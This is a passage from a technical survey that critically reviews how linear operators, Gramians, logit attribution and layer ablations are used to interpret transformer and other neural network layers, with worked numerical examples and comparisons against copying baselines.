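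Any difference between the units must therefore come from the eigenvectors. With one input, the eigenvector is just $B$ scaled to length 1, since

$$W_C W_O B = B\,(B^\top C^\top C B)$$

and the bracket is a number. The ranking therefore ignores observability. If the output depended only on the last unit in the table, that unit would still rank last. Multiplying the Gramians in the other order keeps the eigenvalues but makes the eigenvector proportional to $C^\top$, so the top-ranked unit drops to an importance of zero. The effects in the last column don't have this problem, because each one combines the unit's response to the input with its influence on the output.

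Moon's other example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and two outputs. At the input $(0.3, -0.2)$, the Hankel singular values are 0.198 and 0.003, so small changes to the input affect the output almost entirely along one direction. At $(-2, -2)$, many units barely respond to changes, each unit's controllability is four to six times lower, and the larger singular value falls to 0.060. This dependence on the input is informative, and a single determinant per block can't show it. Moon simply specifies the weights of both networks, names no task, and doesn't remove any units to test the scores. Moon acknowledges that full Gramians would be too large for big networks.

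Gramians fit more naturally in models that are actually recurrent. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies the same ideas to Mamba, a language model that updates a hidden state from token to token, and measures the influence of tokens rather than layers.

### Contributions that add up

In a residual network, each layer adds a correction $c_i$ to the state, so the final state is a sum. If the output is a linear function $w^\top x$ of the final state, then

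$$w^\top x_L = w^\top x_0 + \sum_i w^\top c_i.$$

Each component's contribution can be computed exactly, without fitting an operator. In transformers, a normalisation step before the output stops these contributions from being additive. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) restores additivity by holding the step's divisor constant, as Golden did. This method is called direct logit attribution. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it computes probabilities.

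*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies such a decomposition to three language models that learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". The contributions of all attention heads (the separate units within each attention step) and feed-forward parts add up to the model's logit to within 0.05 nats (natural-log units). No head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so a 1.3-nat lead for one answer needs at least seven heads.

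A sum can be exact and still miss much of what a component does. Consider a state with two entries, of which the output reads only the first. The state starts at $(1, 0)$. Layer 1 adds $0.1$ to the second entry, and layer 2 adds 100 times the second entry to the first:

$$(1, 0) \to (1, 0.1) \to (11, 0.1).$$

The output, 11, is the sum of 1 from the start, 0 from layer 1 and 10 from layer 2. But without layer 1, layer 2 would have nothing to amplify, and the output would be 1.

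Gao and Gao found this situation in practice. About twenty heads in the middle layers record, at each label in the prompt, the class of the preceding sentence. Later heads use these records to determine the answer at the end of the prompt. The middle heads' output at the labels doesn't appear in the sum for the final position, but replacing their activations with those from a slightly different prompt showed that the answer depends on them.

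*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that direct attribution leaves out the effects of later layers. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel a head's output, and later feed-forward layers can turn it into something relevant to the answer. The paper describes the error from omitting later attention heads as correctable in principle because it is linear in the head's output. This linearity holds only if the attention weights stay fixed, but those weights also depend on the state.

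### Removing or replacing a block

The most direct way to measure a block's contribution is to remove it. In a residual network, this means skipping the block's correction and running the later layers as usual. In the example with two entries, removing either layer lowers the output by 10. These decreases add up to 20, but the layers together raised the output by only 10, so removal effects can't be read as shares of a total.

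*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) defines a layer's relevance as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that is lost when the layer is removed. If accuracy falls from 80% to 36% on a task where guessing gets 25%, the relevance is $1 - 11/55 = 0.8$. The paper compares this with a cosine score that takes less compute, one minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output. In the example, layer 1 has a cosine score of only 0.005, although the output depends on it. The paper proves that a transformer's output can depend on a layer even when that layer's cosine score is arbitrarily small. In the language model OLMo, layer 16 barely changes the direction of the state, but removing it lowers accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Across three models, the correlation between the cosine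 score and the change in accuracy was only 0.15 to 0.46 in magnitude.

A block's relevance also depends on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of math problems and by about 1% on a set of programming problems. Removing block 23 of another model, Mistral, improved accuracy on the math problems by about 25%. A score computed from a block's operator alone, such as Liang and colleagues' determinant, can't reflect these differences unless someone fits a new operator for each task.

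The result also depends on what the experimenter puts in the block's place. If a unit always outputs 5, setting it to zero may damage the network badly, but replacing it with the constant 5 leaves the network's output unchanged. Asiaee therefore replaces units with constants or with linear functions of the remaining units, and adds the constants to the next layer's biases. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) instead describes replacing a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. However, the order of the units inside a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, so the average may combine weights of unrelated units and do more damage than removing the layer.

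Retraining after a replacement hides the differences that the scores are meant to measure. When Asiaee kept only a quarter of the hidden units in one feed-forward layer of an image transformer and then trained it for ten more epochs, randomly chosen units gave 85.30% accuracy. This was higher than the accuracy with units chosen by any of the scores, and higher than the original model's 84.62%.

Removing components one at a time also underestimates the contribution of those that can stand in for each other. If either of two heads can supply the answer, the model loses it only when both are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much the effect of removing a component grows once others are gone. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that, in the language model LLaMA-2-7B, 21 of the 31 layers tested can each be removed alone with an increase of less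 than 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This doesn't show that the model could do without all 21 at once.

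## How well linear operators fit trained transformers

Linear operators should fit transformers better than they fit small digit classifiers, because a transformer's states keep the same width throughout and each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Researchers who fitted matrices to trained language models have reported scores of around 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But when the corrections are small, simply assuming that the next state equals the present one also predicts it well, without any fitting.

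### Copying the previous state

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how linear the step between adjacent layers is in transformer decoders, the type behind most language models. They normalised the states before and after a layer, then found the matrix that maps one set to the other with the smallest squared error. Their linearity score runs from 0 to 1, and adjacent layers reach about 0.99. The score fell markedly when they subtracted the previous layer's state, leaving only the layer's own contribution. Individual blocks also add vectors of small norm, so neighbouring states point in nearly the same direction.

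A little algebra connects these findings. Let $X$ hold the states before a layer and $Y$ the states after it. If $A$ is the best matrix for predicting $Y$, then $A - I$ is the best matrix for predicting the update $Y - X$, because both leave the same remainder:

$$Y - AX = (Y - X) - (A - I)X.$$

The two scores differ only in what one divides the remainder by:

$$R^2_{\text{state}} = 1 - \frac{\|Y - AX\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}, \qquad R^2_{\text{update}} = 1 - \frac{\|Y - AX\|_F^2}{\|Y - X\|_F^2}.$$

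If every update is a tenth as long as the state and perpendicular to it, copying the state ($A = I$) gives $R^2_{\text{state}} = 1 - 0.01/1.01 \approx 0.99$ and $R^2_{\text{update}} = 0$. A layer can therefore have an $R^2_{\text{state}}$ of 0.99 even if no matrix can predict any part of its update.

The unusually large activations that Ostrow and colleagues pointed out in transformers can hide even bigger changes. For example, a state might have one entry that stays at 100 and many other entries whose combined length is 10. If a layer replaces those other entries with a perpendicular vector of the same length, the state moves by about 14.1, while its total length is about 100.5. Copying the input as the prediction then gives a relative error of 0.14 and explains 98% of the squared length, even though the layer replaced everything except one constant. Subtracting the average state before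 fitting would reveal the change, as long as the large entry is the same for all inputs.

### One operator for 36 layers

Kayal and Dashti compare their operator with copying, which makes their results easier to judge. They ran 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, through Qwen2.5-3B. The model has 36 layers, so each subject gives 3,600 transitions, and they fitted one operator of rank 100 to all of them. To measure the error, they gave the operator the true state at each layer and compared its prediction with the true next state. Errors therefore don't carry over from one layer to the next, whereas they would if the operator ran on its own predictions.

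The relative error averages 0.184 across layers and subjects, with individual subjects ranging from 0.121 to 0.207. The operator fits poorly at the first and last transitions, as mentioned earlier, and explains only 35% of the variance at the second transition and 48% at the third. The fits at these four transitions correspond to relative errors of roughly 1.02, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.52, in order of depth. These four account for nearly half of the total error, and the other 32 transitions average about 0.11.

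The poor fit in the first layers may be partly due to least squares, which gives more weight to states with larger norms, as in the earlier example of the doubling block. If the state after the first layer had a tenth the norm of a typical later state, the same relative error would count a hundredth as much in the fit, but the reported average weights all layers equally.

For five randomly chosen subjects, Kayal and Dashti also tried copying and a kernel version of DMD:

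| Prediction of the next state | Mean relative error | One minus its square |
|---|---|---|
| Linear operator, rank 100 | 0.190 | 0.96 |
| Copy of the previous state | 0.245 | 0.94 |
| Best Gaussian kernel | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because squaring an average error gives less weight to bad layers than averaging the squared errors does. (For all 57 subjects, the properly averaged variance explained is 0.91, while $1 - 0.184^2$ is 0.97.) Still, the column puts the operator and copying on the same scale, and most of the operator's score comes from continuity. The operator's error is about 22% lower than that of copying, or about 40% lower in squared terms. By this rough estimate, the operator accounts for about 40% of the squared size of the updates, which is a real result but far below 99%.

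The comparison puts the operator at a disadvantage because its predictions all lie in a 100-dimensional space, while copying preserves all 2,048 entries. Fitting a rank-100 operator to the updates and adding the previous state back would remove this disadvantage. However, copying is too weak a baseline because it ignores any growth in the states. If states grew by 10% per layer without changing direction, copying would have an error of 0.09, and multiplying by 1.1 would have none. A baseline with one adjustable factor would show how much of the 22% comes from growth alone. Kayal and Dashti report the copying error only as an average over depth, so their results don't show whether the operator beats copying in the middle layers, where they call the network near-linear.

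They do not report testing the one-step error on new questions. Overfitting is probably modest, since each predicted entry depends on 100 coefficients fitted to 3,600 transitions, but the 36 transitions from each question are far from independent.

*DMDIntel* (2026) describes a delay-coordinate version of DMD for language models. An operator that uses delay coordinates needs a stronger baseline, because two successive states are enough for a straight-line extrapolation to the next one, $2x_l - x_{l-1}$.

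#### Why the kernel did worse

The kernel version was meant to capture nonlinearity that a plain matrix misses. Kayal and Dashti tried Gaussian functions of five widths, with and without rescaling the data to vary equally in all directions. An error above 1 is worse than always predicting zero. Without rescaling, the error rose from 0.64 for the narrowest functions to 11.83 for the widest.

Kayal and Dashti take this result as a reason to use the linear operator, which is sensible in practice, but the result is poor evidence that the layers are linear. Their widest Gaussian was twice as wide as the typical distance between two states. Over such distances it is nearly quadratic, and combinations of many such functions can closely approximate any linear function. A numerically stable fit should therefore have had an error close to the linear fit's 0.190. An error 60 times as large suggests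 numerical problems, and Kayal and Dashti mention that the matrix of similarities between states, which the method has to invert, can be ill-conditioned. In the digit classifier that Sugishita and colleagues studied, Gaussian functions clearly improved on a linear fit.

### Fingerprints of exam subjects

Kayal and Dashti call the subspace spanned by a subject's 50 strongest modes its fingerprint, and measure the distance between two fingerprints by the angles between the subspaces. A subject's nearest neighbour usually belongs to the same broad category.

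The fingerprints are also reproducible. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's 100 questions in half and fitted the halves separately, 97% of the fingerprints from one half were closest to the same subject's fingerprint from the other half, against 2% by chance. They also compared the fingerprints with the meanings of the subject names, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. The two measures gave the same nearest neighbour for 33% of subjects, against 2% by chance, but the correlation between the two distances over all pairs of subjects was only 0.20. The disagreements include college computer science, econometrics and computer security, whose fingerprints all have machine learning among their nearest neighbours. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply the same kind of quantitative reasoning to these subjects.

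The share of neighbours in the same category is the same with all 100 modes as with the top 50, which adds to the earlier doubt that the modes may reflect where the states lie as much as how the model transforms them. The subspace spanned by all 100 modes doesn't depend on the eigenvalues or the individual eigenvectors, because in the formula for the modes, $\phi = Y V_r \Sigma_r^{-1} w$, a full set of independent eigenvectors $w$ spans the whole reduced space. The modes together therefore span the same space as the columns of $Y V_r$.

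If the layers changed nothing, so that $Y = X$, this space would be spanned by the leading 100 principal directions of the hidden states. Copying the current state predicts the next one to within about 25%, so the real fingerprint may be close to that space. This follows from the formulas, but Kayal and Dashti do not report it. They do acknowledge among their limitations that they did not test the average hidden state or the principal subspace of the states, and that either might reproduce the match with categories and meanings.

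Kayal and Dashti found similar results in seven models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama-3.1-8B. Median variance explained was between 0.987 and 0.998, and 93% to 100% of fingerprints matched their other half. Models that did better on MMLU also had fingerprints that agreed better with the categories (rank correlation 0.79), though this correlation depends heavily on the weakest model. All seven are base models, without further training to follow instructions, and all the questions were in English. Kayal and Dashti did not intervene on any mode, so they do not claim that the models rely on these directions.

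### Measuring the fit against the update

Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, build the comparison with copying into their measure. They fit a separate operator to each layer, after subtracting the mean and rescaling the states so that all directions vary equally. A few huge activations therefore can't dominate the result. They then divide the size of the fitting error by the size of the update:

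$$\eta = \frac{\|Y - AX\|_F}{\|Y - X\|_F}.$$

A value of 1 means that the operator does no better than copying, and 0 means a perfect fit. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, $\eta$ rises with depth. The last column follows from theirs by arithmetic:

| Layers | $\eta$ | Share of the squared update explained, $1 - \eta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 11 to 21 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 22 to 31 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

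The corresponding ratio for Kayal and Dashti is $0.190/0.245 \approx 0.78$. One would expect it to be higher, because they fit one operator to all layers without a constant term, and Dhor and Chen found that pooling layers makes predictions worse. The two numbers also come from different models and scalings, so the gap between them means little. Neither group finds updates that are 99% linear.

Kim and colleagues caution that $\eta$ can be large for a layer that hardly changes the state, even if the absolute error is tiny, so they use it mainly to flag unreliable fits. $\eta$ also depends on the amount of data, since an unrestricted fit to fewer inputs than dimensions would bring it to zero.

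#### Do larger models become more linear?

Kim and colleagues find that $\eta$ increases with model size, from 25 million to 7 billion parameters, so the linear approximation becomes less reliable. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite trend. It replaces the dynamics of GPT-2-large with a linear system of only 32 dimensions, on tasks such as detecting irony or hate speech. This system reproduces almost perfectly how strongly adding a vector to the state at each layer shifts the final output. When the size of the linear system is fixed, the agreement improves steadily as the language model gets larger.

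Both results can be true because they concern different quantities. A layer may add a large correction that depends on other words in the text, which no matrix can predict from the state of one token, and still pass on a small added vector almost unchanged. Such a layer would be hard to fit by the first measure and easy to fit by the second. The linear system is also accurate only "within context", whereas a single matrix for all texts would have to average over very different situations.

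*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) examines feed-forward blocks without attention. It computes the best linear map with a constant term for each block and uses that map's accuracy as the upper limit for linear replacements. It then trains small layers to test what the linear map misses, for instance by adding products of pairs of inputs. It concludes that a block's linearity depends on what the block learned in training and differs between blocks of the same architecture. A single linearity score for a whole model can therefore hide large differences between its parts. Where the linear map works well, it can replace the block with almost no loss and an eighth of the parameters. (A standard block widens a state of $d$ numbers to $4d$ and narrows it again, which takes $8d^2$ weights, while a single matrix takes $d^2$.)

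### Predicting which training runs fail

Kim and colleagues mainly want to predict, before training begins, whether a transformer will diverge, meaning that its loss or gradients blow up. They fit operators to the layers of the untrained network and compute the fraction of eigenvalues with magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05. They argue that such eigenvalues damp disturbances only weakly, so noise from large training steps can build up.

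On a small memory task, this fraction predicted divergence with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run that diverged gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run that did not, and 0.5 is chance. The best gradient-based predictor tested reached 0.758.

A simple rule that uses no eigenvalues predicts divergence about as well as the method of Kim and colleagues. Their comparison covers 214 runs with six treatments of normalisation. Of the 84 runs without normalisation, 81 diverged, and none of the other 130 did. A rule that predicts divergence whenever normalisation is missing would therefore be wrong about three runs and have an AUROC of 0.989, which is within the confidence interval that Kim and colleagues give for their own score, 0.986 to 1.00.

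The eigenvalues also don't have their usual meaning here. With DeepNorm, one of the normalisation methods, every eigenvalue was larger than 1.05. If the same operator acted repeatedly, every mode would grow, yet all 12 runs were stable. Kim and colleagues give several reasons for such mismatches, including that the data are rescaled and that the fit is only a local approximation.

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence by adding a training penalty that moves eigenvalues away from the risky ranges. In networks without normalisation, trained with large steps, the penalty reduced failures from 16 of 24 runs to 3. A penalty on the Jacobian that used about as much compute left 11 failures. In normalised language models trained on ordinary text, failures fell from 11 of 72 to 3. Controlling the fitted spectrum therefore seems to help training, regardless of how one judges the prediction score.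 These results don't show that the spectrum of a trained model explains what its layers compute.

### Repeating a block instead of a matrix

A network might reuse one computation at many layers without that computation being linear. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. This is the study discussed earlier that averages patches before applying DMD. Its central claim is that a few distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce the work of all the layers.

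Jacobs and colleagues first measure how similar the states at different layers are and divide the network into stretches of similar layers. Dividing the 12 layers of DINOv2-Base, a widely used image model, into two stretches gives layers 1 to 7 and 8 to 12. They then train one new transformer block for each stretch and apply it as many times as the stretch has layers. They train the blocks to match the original state at every layer, including the last, which rules out a surrogate that reaches the right final state through completely different intermediate states.

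The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of images. The other columns give a segmentation score (higher is better) and the error in estimating depth from a photograph (lower is better).

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Surrogate | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
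| Surrogate | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-Small | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-Base | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

A surrogate with two blocks recovers 96% of the original model's accuracy on ImageNet, and one with three recovers 98%. The surrogates do less well on tasks that need detail about individual patches. Even the four-block surrogate, which beats DINOv2-Small at classification, is slightly worse than it on these tasks.

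An operator that predicts each layer well from the true previous state may still fail when it runs on its own outputs. Jacobs and colleagues first trained their surrogate's blocks only on such one-step predictions, which Kayal and Dashti also use to evaluate their operator. When the resulting three-block model ran on its own outputs, it classified only 3.9% of images correctly. Accuracy rose to 72.7% when training included the model's own predictions as inputs, and training all the blocks together brought another large gain.

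Each repeated block also receives the layer number and uses it to rescale its outputs, so the map is not exactly the same at every step. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this makes the system non-autonomous. The layer number adds only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the computation seems to be shared within a stretch. Swapping layers within a stretch also preserved accuracy, while moving a layer to another stretch made the model collapse. But their method reconstructs the states of untrained networks even better than those of trained ones, so some of the similarity between layers comes from the architecture.

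A repeated nonlinear block can do things that a repeated matrix can't. Applying a matrix $A$ seven times and then a matrix $B$ five times is still one linear map, $B^5 A^7$. Repeating the nonlinear map $f(x) = \tfrac12(3x - x^3)$ from the section on liftings separates positive from negative inputs more sharply at every step, which no matrix can do. The blocks of Jacobs and colleagues also contain attention, so each application mixes information between patches. The success of these blocks therefore shows that layers resemble each other, but not whether any layer is close to linear.

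#### What DMD adds

Jacobs and colleagues also fit a matrix of rank 10 to the averaged and rescaled states of DINOv2-Giant, a larger version of the model. The eigenvalues lie just inside the unit circle, close to 1. They are closest to 1 for the classification token, which collects information about the whole image, and more spread out for the patches. Jacobs and colleagues interpret this as slow contraction towards a small set of directions, but they publish the eigenvalues without a comparison to copying each state unchanged. The eigenvalues would also be near 1 if neighbouring states were merely similar, as the residual connection tends to make them.

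They have other evidence for contraction. States from images of the same class end up in the same region, and when they add a small random vector to a state, the later states turn back towards their original direction. Some of this turning could occur because the states grow longer with depth. A perpendicular disturbance of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees. If the state then grows to length 50 while the disturbance stays unchanged, the angle shrinks to 1.1 degrees.

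If separate classes are separate attracting states of a repeated block, a single matrix is unsuitable for describing them. Liu and colleagues proved that no continuous finite-dimensional lifting can keep such states apart and remain exact (see the section on liftings).

The low rank of the fitted matrix doesn't carry over to the network's weights either. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) trains a vision transformer from scratch that applies the same block at every step. The shared weight matrices have a high rank, and the classification token's state spreads over more directions over successive steps. A few modes may summarise the states' average movement, but this block uses many more directions to produce it.

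### Replacing blocks to save computation

Some researchers replace transformer blocks with matrices because a matrix requires less computation. Cannistraci et al. (2026), in *TOAST*, do this in several vision transformers. They compute each linear map with a closed formula, without further training, and test the models on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. They report that the replacement reduces parameters and computation while accuracy stays the same or sometimes improves.

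This result supports linear operators less strongly than it seems to, even though the rest of the network has to work with the matrix's output. One of the replacements is the identity function, which is the same as the copying baseline. If a network works equally well with a block deleted, a matrix's success in its place is very little evidence of what the block did. As the section on component contributions mentioned, most layers of LLaMA-2-7B can be removed individually with little loss in performance.

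The choice of blocks adds to this problem. *Foundation Models on a Budget* (2024), which describes a similar method, uses mean squared error to find blocks that produce similar representations. When the error is measured between a block's input and output, a low value means that copying the input already approximates the output well. The method then picks the blocks where a linear map can improve least on copying. To learn about the network, one would instead replace the blocks that change the state most, and compare the accuracy with the matrix to the accuracy with the block deleted. If a network scored 80% intact, 50% without a block and 74% with a matrix in its place, the matrix would recover 24 of the 30 lost percentage points.

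In *Dynamic mode decomposition along depth in vision transformers* (2026), Aswani and Jabari also move from small residual networks to vision transformers. They test, according to Kayal and Dashti, whether a low-rank linear operator can replace a series of blocks, with the aim of compressing the model. A matrix of rank 10 maps every state to a 10-dimensional space and discards the rest, including everything the original residual blocks would have carried forward unchanged. Adding the low-rank matrix's output to the state, as a residual layer does, avoids this loss without additional parameters.

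## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Liang and colleagues judged their pixel weights by looking at heat maps, and their ranking of layers by whether it matched human expectations. Both checks concern plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They worry, for example, that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

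Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than the punctuation and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Models reputed to be "inherently interpretable" have to pass the same tests as any others. Being able to analyse a chain of matrices easily is no evidence that the network works like one.

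### Comparing outputs

The easiest test replaces the blocks with the operators and compares the new outputs with the old ones. The new outputs should be judged against the network's own answers, because an explanation has to account for the network's mistakes too. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct labels for this reason. Two versions of a network can also have similar accuracies and still disagree often. When Aswani and colleagues replaced the last hidden layer of their digit classifier, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.8%, so the two versions could agree on anything from 93.0% to 98.6% of the images.

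Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models with identical outputs differently. The assumption is false in general, since two programs can sort every list correctly with different algorithms. But it is still a fair objection to block credit that rescaling ReLU units changes it, because rescaling only changes the scale of the network's intermediate numbers.

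A linear approximation that matches the network on new inputs from the same distribution may not match it on inputs from a different one. For a single ReLU with standard normal inputs, the best linear fit, $0.5x + 0.40$, explains 73% of the output's variance. If the mean of the inputs shifts to 3, nearly all of them are positive and the ReLU returns them unchanged. The same line now predicts 1.9 on average instead of 3, and its $R^2$ is about $-0.46$, which is worse than always predicting the mean output.

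The operators that Kayal and Dashti fitted to 57 exam subjects would allow a similar test on a language model. One could use the physics operator to predict the states that law questions produce. If it did as well as the law operator, the difference between the two fingerprints would not be evidence that the model processes the subjects differently. Kayal and Dashti don't report this comparison.

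### Letting the operators run freely

Comparing intermediate states is a stricter test, but the result depends on the operators' inputs. Let $x_0, \dots, x_m$ be the network's true states. The one-step error of block $i$, $x_i - K_i x_{i-1}$, uses the true previous state as input. In a free run, each operator instead takes the previous operator's prediction as input.

A short calculation connects the two. Let $P_i = K_m \cdots K_{i+1}$ be the product of all operators after block $i$, with $P_m = I$. Since $P_{i-1} = P_i K_i$,

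$$P_i x_i - P_{i-1} x_{i-1} = P_i\,(x_i - K_i x_{i-1}).$$

Adding these equations for $i = 1, \dots, m$ cancels every term on the left except the first and last:

$$x_m - K_m \cdots K_1 x_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} K_m \cdots K_{i+1}\,(x_i - K_i x_{i-1}).$$

This holds for any blocks, however nonlinear, and for lifted states. Appending a constant 1 to the state covers operators with constant terms. The final error is the sum of the one-step errors after each has passed through all the later operators.

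Suppose there are 36 blocks, each one-step error has length 0.1, and every operator multiplies all directions by the same factor:

| Factor | Final error if all errors point the same way | Final error if they are mutually perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 29.9 | 6.7 |

If a network leaves a state of length 1 unchanged through all 36 layers, an operator that multiplies the state by 0.9 and one that multiplies it by 1.1 both have a one-step error of 10% at every layer. When each operator is applied repeatedly to its own output, the first ends with a state of length 0.02 and the second with one of length 30.9. The average one-step error of 0.184 that Kayal and Dashti report therefore doesn't determine how far their operator would drift over 36 layers. An operator whose eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle can still produce large errors, as the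 earlier matrix with 0.5 on its diagonal and 10 above it shows.

Jacobs and colleagues count a surrogate as successful only if, in a free run, its expected distance from the true state stays below a fixed tolerance at every layer. They warn that similar states don't prove similar computation, because layers can produce similar states in entirely different ways. For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, they report the agreement layer by layer, separately for the classification token and the patches. The surrogates matched the original network better when its training had randomly skipped layers more often.

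An analyst can also keep the one-step errors as fixed extra terms, so that the chain reproduces every state exactly for one input. The analyst can then calculate how much of the output comes from the errors rather than the operators. If most of it comes from the errors, the exact match explains little. The errors would also change with the input, so the corrected chain may not be accurate for any other input.

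### Two layers that cancel

Suppose $x$ takes the values $1$, $-1$, $2$ and $-2$ with equal probability, and a layer $g$ swaps the magnitudes 1 and 2 while keeping the sign. The best linear fit has slope

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{2}{2.5} = 0.8,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.64. A second layer of the same kind has the same best fit. The product of the two fits predicts $0.64x$, but two swaps return exactly $x$. With 36 such layers the network still returns $x$, while the product multiplies it by $0.8^{36} \approx 0.0003$.

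No other linear operator would fit either layer better, but the second layer uses information that the first fit discards. For $x = 1$, the one-step errors are $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$ and $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$. By the identity, the final error is $0.8 \times 1.2 - 0.6 = 0.36$, which equals $1 - 0.64$.

Fitting the two operators jointly to the output would lead to a different mistake. Slopes of 1 and 1 fit the output perfectly, as if neither layer did anything, although both layers change every input. Checking the middle state would expose the mistake, since the $R^2$ there drops from 0.64 to 0.60, but even 0.64 is a poor fit.

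The fits also wrongly predict the effect of removing a layer. With only one swap left, the best slope from input to output falls by 20%, from 1 to 0.8. In the chain of separately fitted operators, removing one factor instead raises the slope by 25%, from 0.64 to 0.8.

### Changing a state

A test by intervention adds a change $\delta$ to the state after block $i$ and runs the rest of the network. A linear chain predicts that the output changes by

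$$K_m \cdots K_{i+1}\,\delta,$$

and one can compare this with the measured change. For the edit to the toy network's state in the first section, the fitted matrix predicted a rise of 1 in the output, a third of the true effect.

The result depends on which changes one tries. Very small changes mostly test whether the operator matches the Jacobian. Activation patching, which replaces a state with the state from another input, tests larger changes that lead to states the network produces. Many published tests erase parts of the input. If an explanation marks certain words as important, erasing them should change the decision, and erasing the others shouldn't. These tests assume that the parts contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out without necessarily endorsing the assumption.

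### Can more data pin down the spectrum?

Dhor and Chen ask whether a structure researchers find in a model belongs to the model or comes from the method they used to find it. The question arose with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features. Training them on the same model from different random seeds produces noticeably different features.

They start from the equation in the section on time steps, which treats what attention adds to a token's state as a control input $u_l$, and lift the state to $N$ observables $\Psi$:

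$$\Psi(x_{l+1}) \approx A_l\,\Psi(x_l) + B_l\,u_l.$$

The observables are principal components of the states and random Fourier features, which are cosine waves along random directions. The eigenvalues of $A_l$ don't depend on the basis chosen for these observables. Dhor and Chen prove that a least-squares fit to $M$ samples recovers these eigenvalues with an error of order $M^{-1/2}$, so that four times as much data halves the error. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate. The main theorem requires the following:

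- The layer takes every combination of the observables to another combination of them, whatever attention adds.
- The control inputs vary in all directions and are uncorrelated with the lifted state.
- The observables and control inputs have no heavy tails. A variant of the method relaxes this condition.
- The matrix $A_l$ has a full set of eigenvectors that aren't too close to one another, and its eigenvalues are a minimum distance apart.

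Dhor and Chen show that a looser bound for the eigenvalues holds without the minimum distance, which is still needed for the eigenvectors. For GPT-2 small, they estimate that the guarantee for eigenvalues starts at about $10^7$ samples and the guarantee for eigenvectors at about $6 \times 10^{16}$.

Nobody knows the true eigenvalues of a trained language model. Dhor and Chen therefore split their samples, taken from Wikipedia articles, into two halves with no document in common. They fitted a matrix to each half, paired up the eigenvalues and recorded the largest difference. The theorem predicts that this difference shrinks with an exponent of $-0.5$. The last column follows from the measured exponents:

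| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | $-0.286 \pm 0.007$ | 11 times as much |
| Gemma-2-2B | $-0.329 \pm 0.024$ | 8 times as much |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | $-0.506 \pm 0.031$ | 4 times as much |

Only Qwen3-8B-Base reaches the predicted rate, and only for the largest difference, the one the theorem bounds. The median difference shrinks with an exponent of $-0.338$. Dhor and Chen tested several explanations for the slow rates in the other two models. Heavy tails aren't responsible, because a more robust estimator gives nearly the same results. They attribute the slow rates to having too little data relative to each fit's threshold. The supporting correlation is weak ($-0.28$), and the fits for Qwen3-8B-Base go against this explanation. Still, the spectrum becomes more reproducible with more data in all three models.

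#### Ablations in GPT-2 small

Dhor and Chen tested whether the modes matter to a known behaviour, indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out which attention heads in GPT-2 small do this. On 4,096 such prompts, Dhor and Chen removed selected directions from the state at layer 9 and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell:

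| Directions removed | 8 directions | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Random directions | at most 7% | at most 7% |

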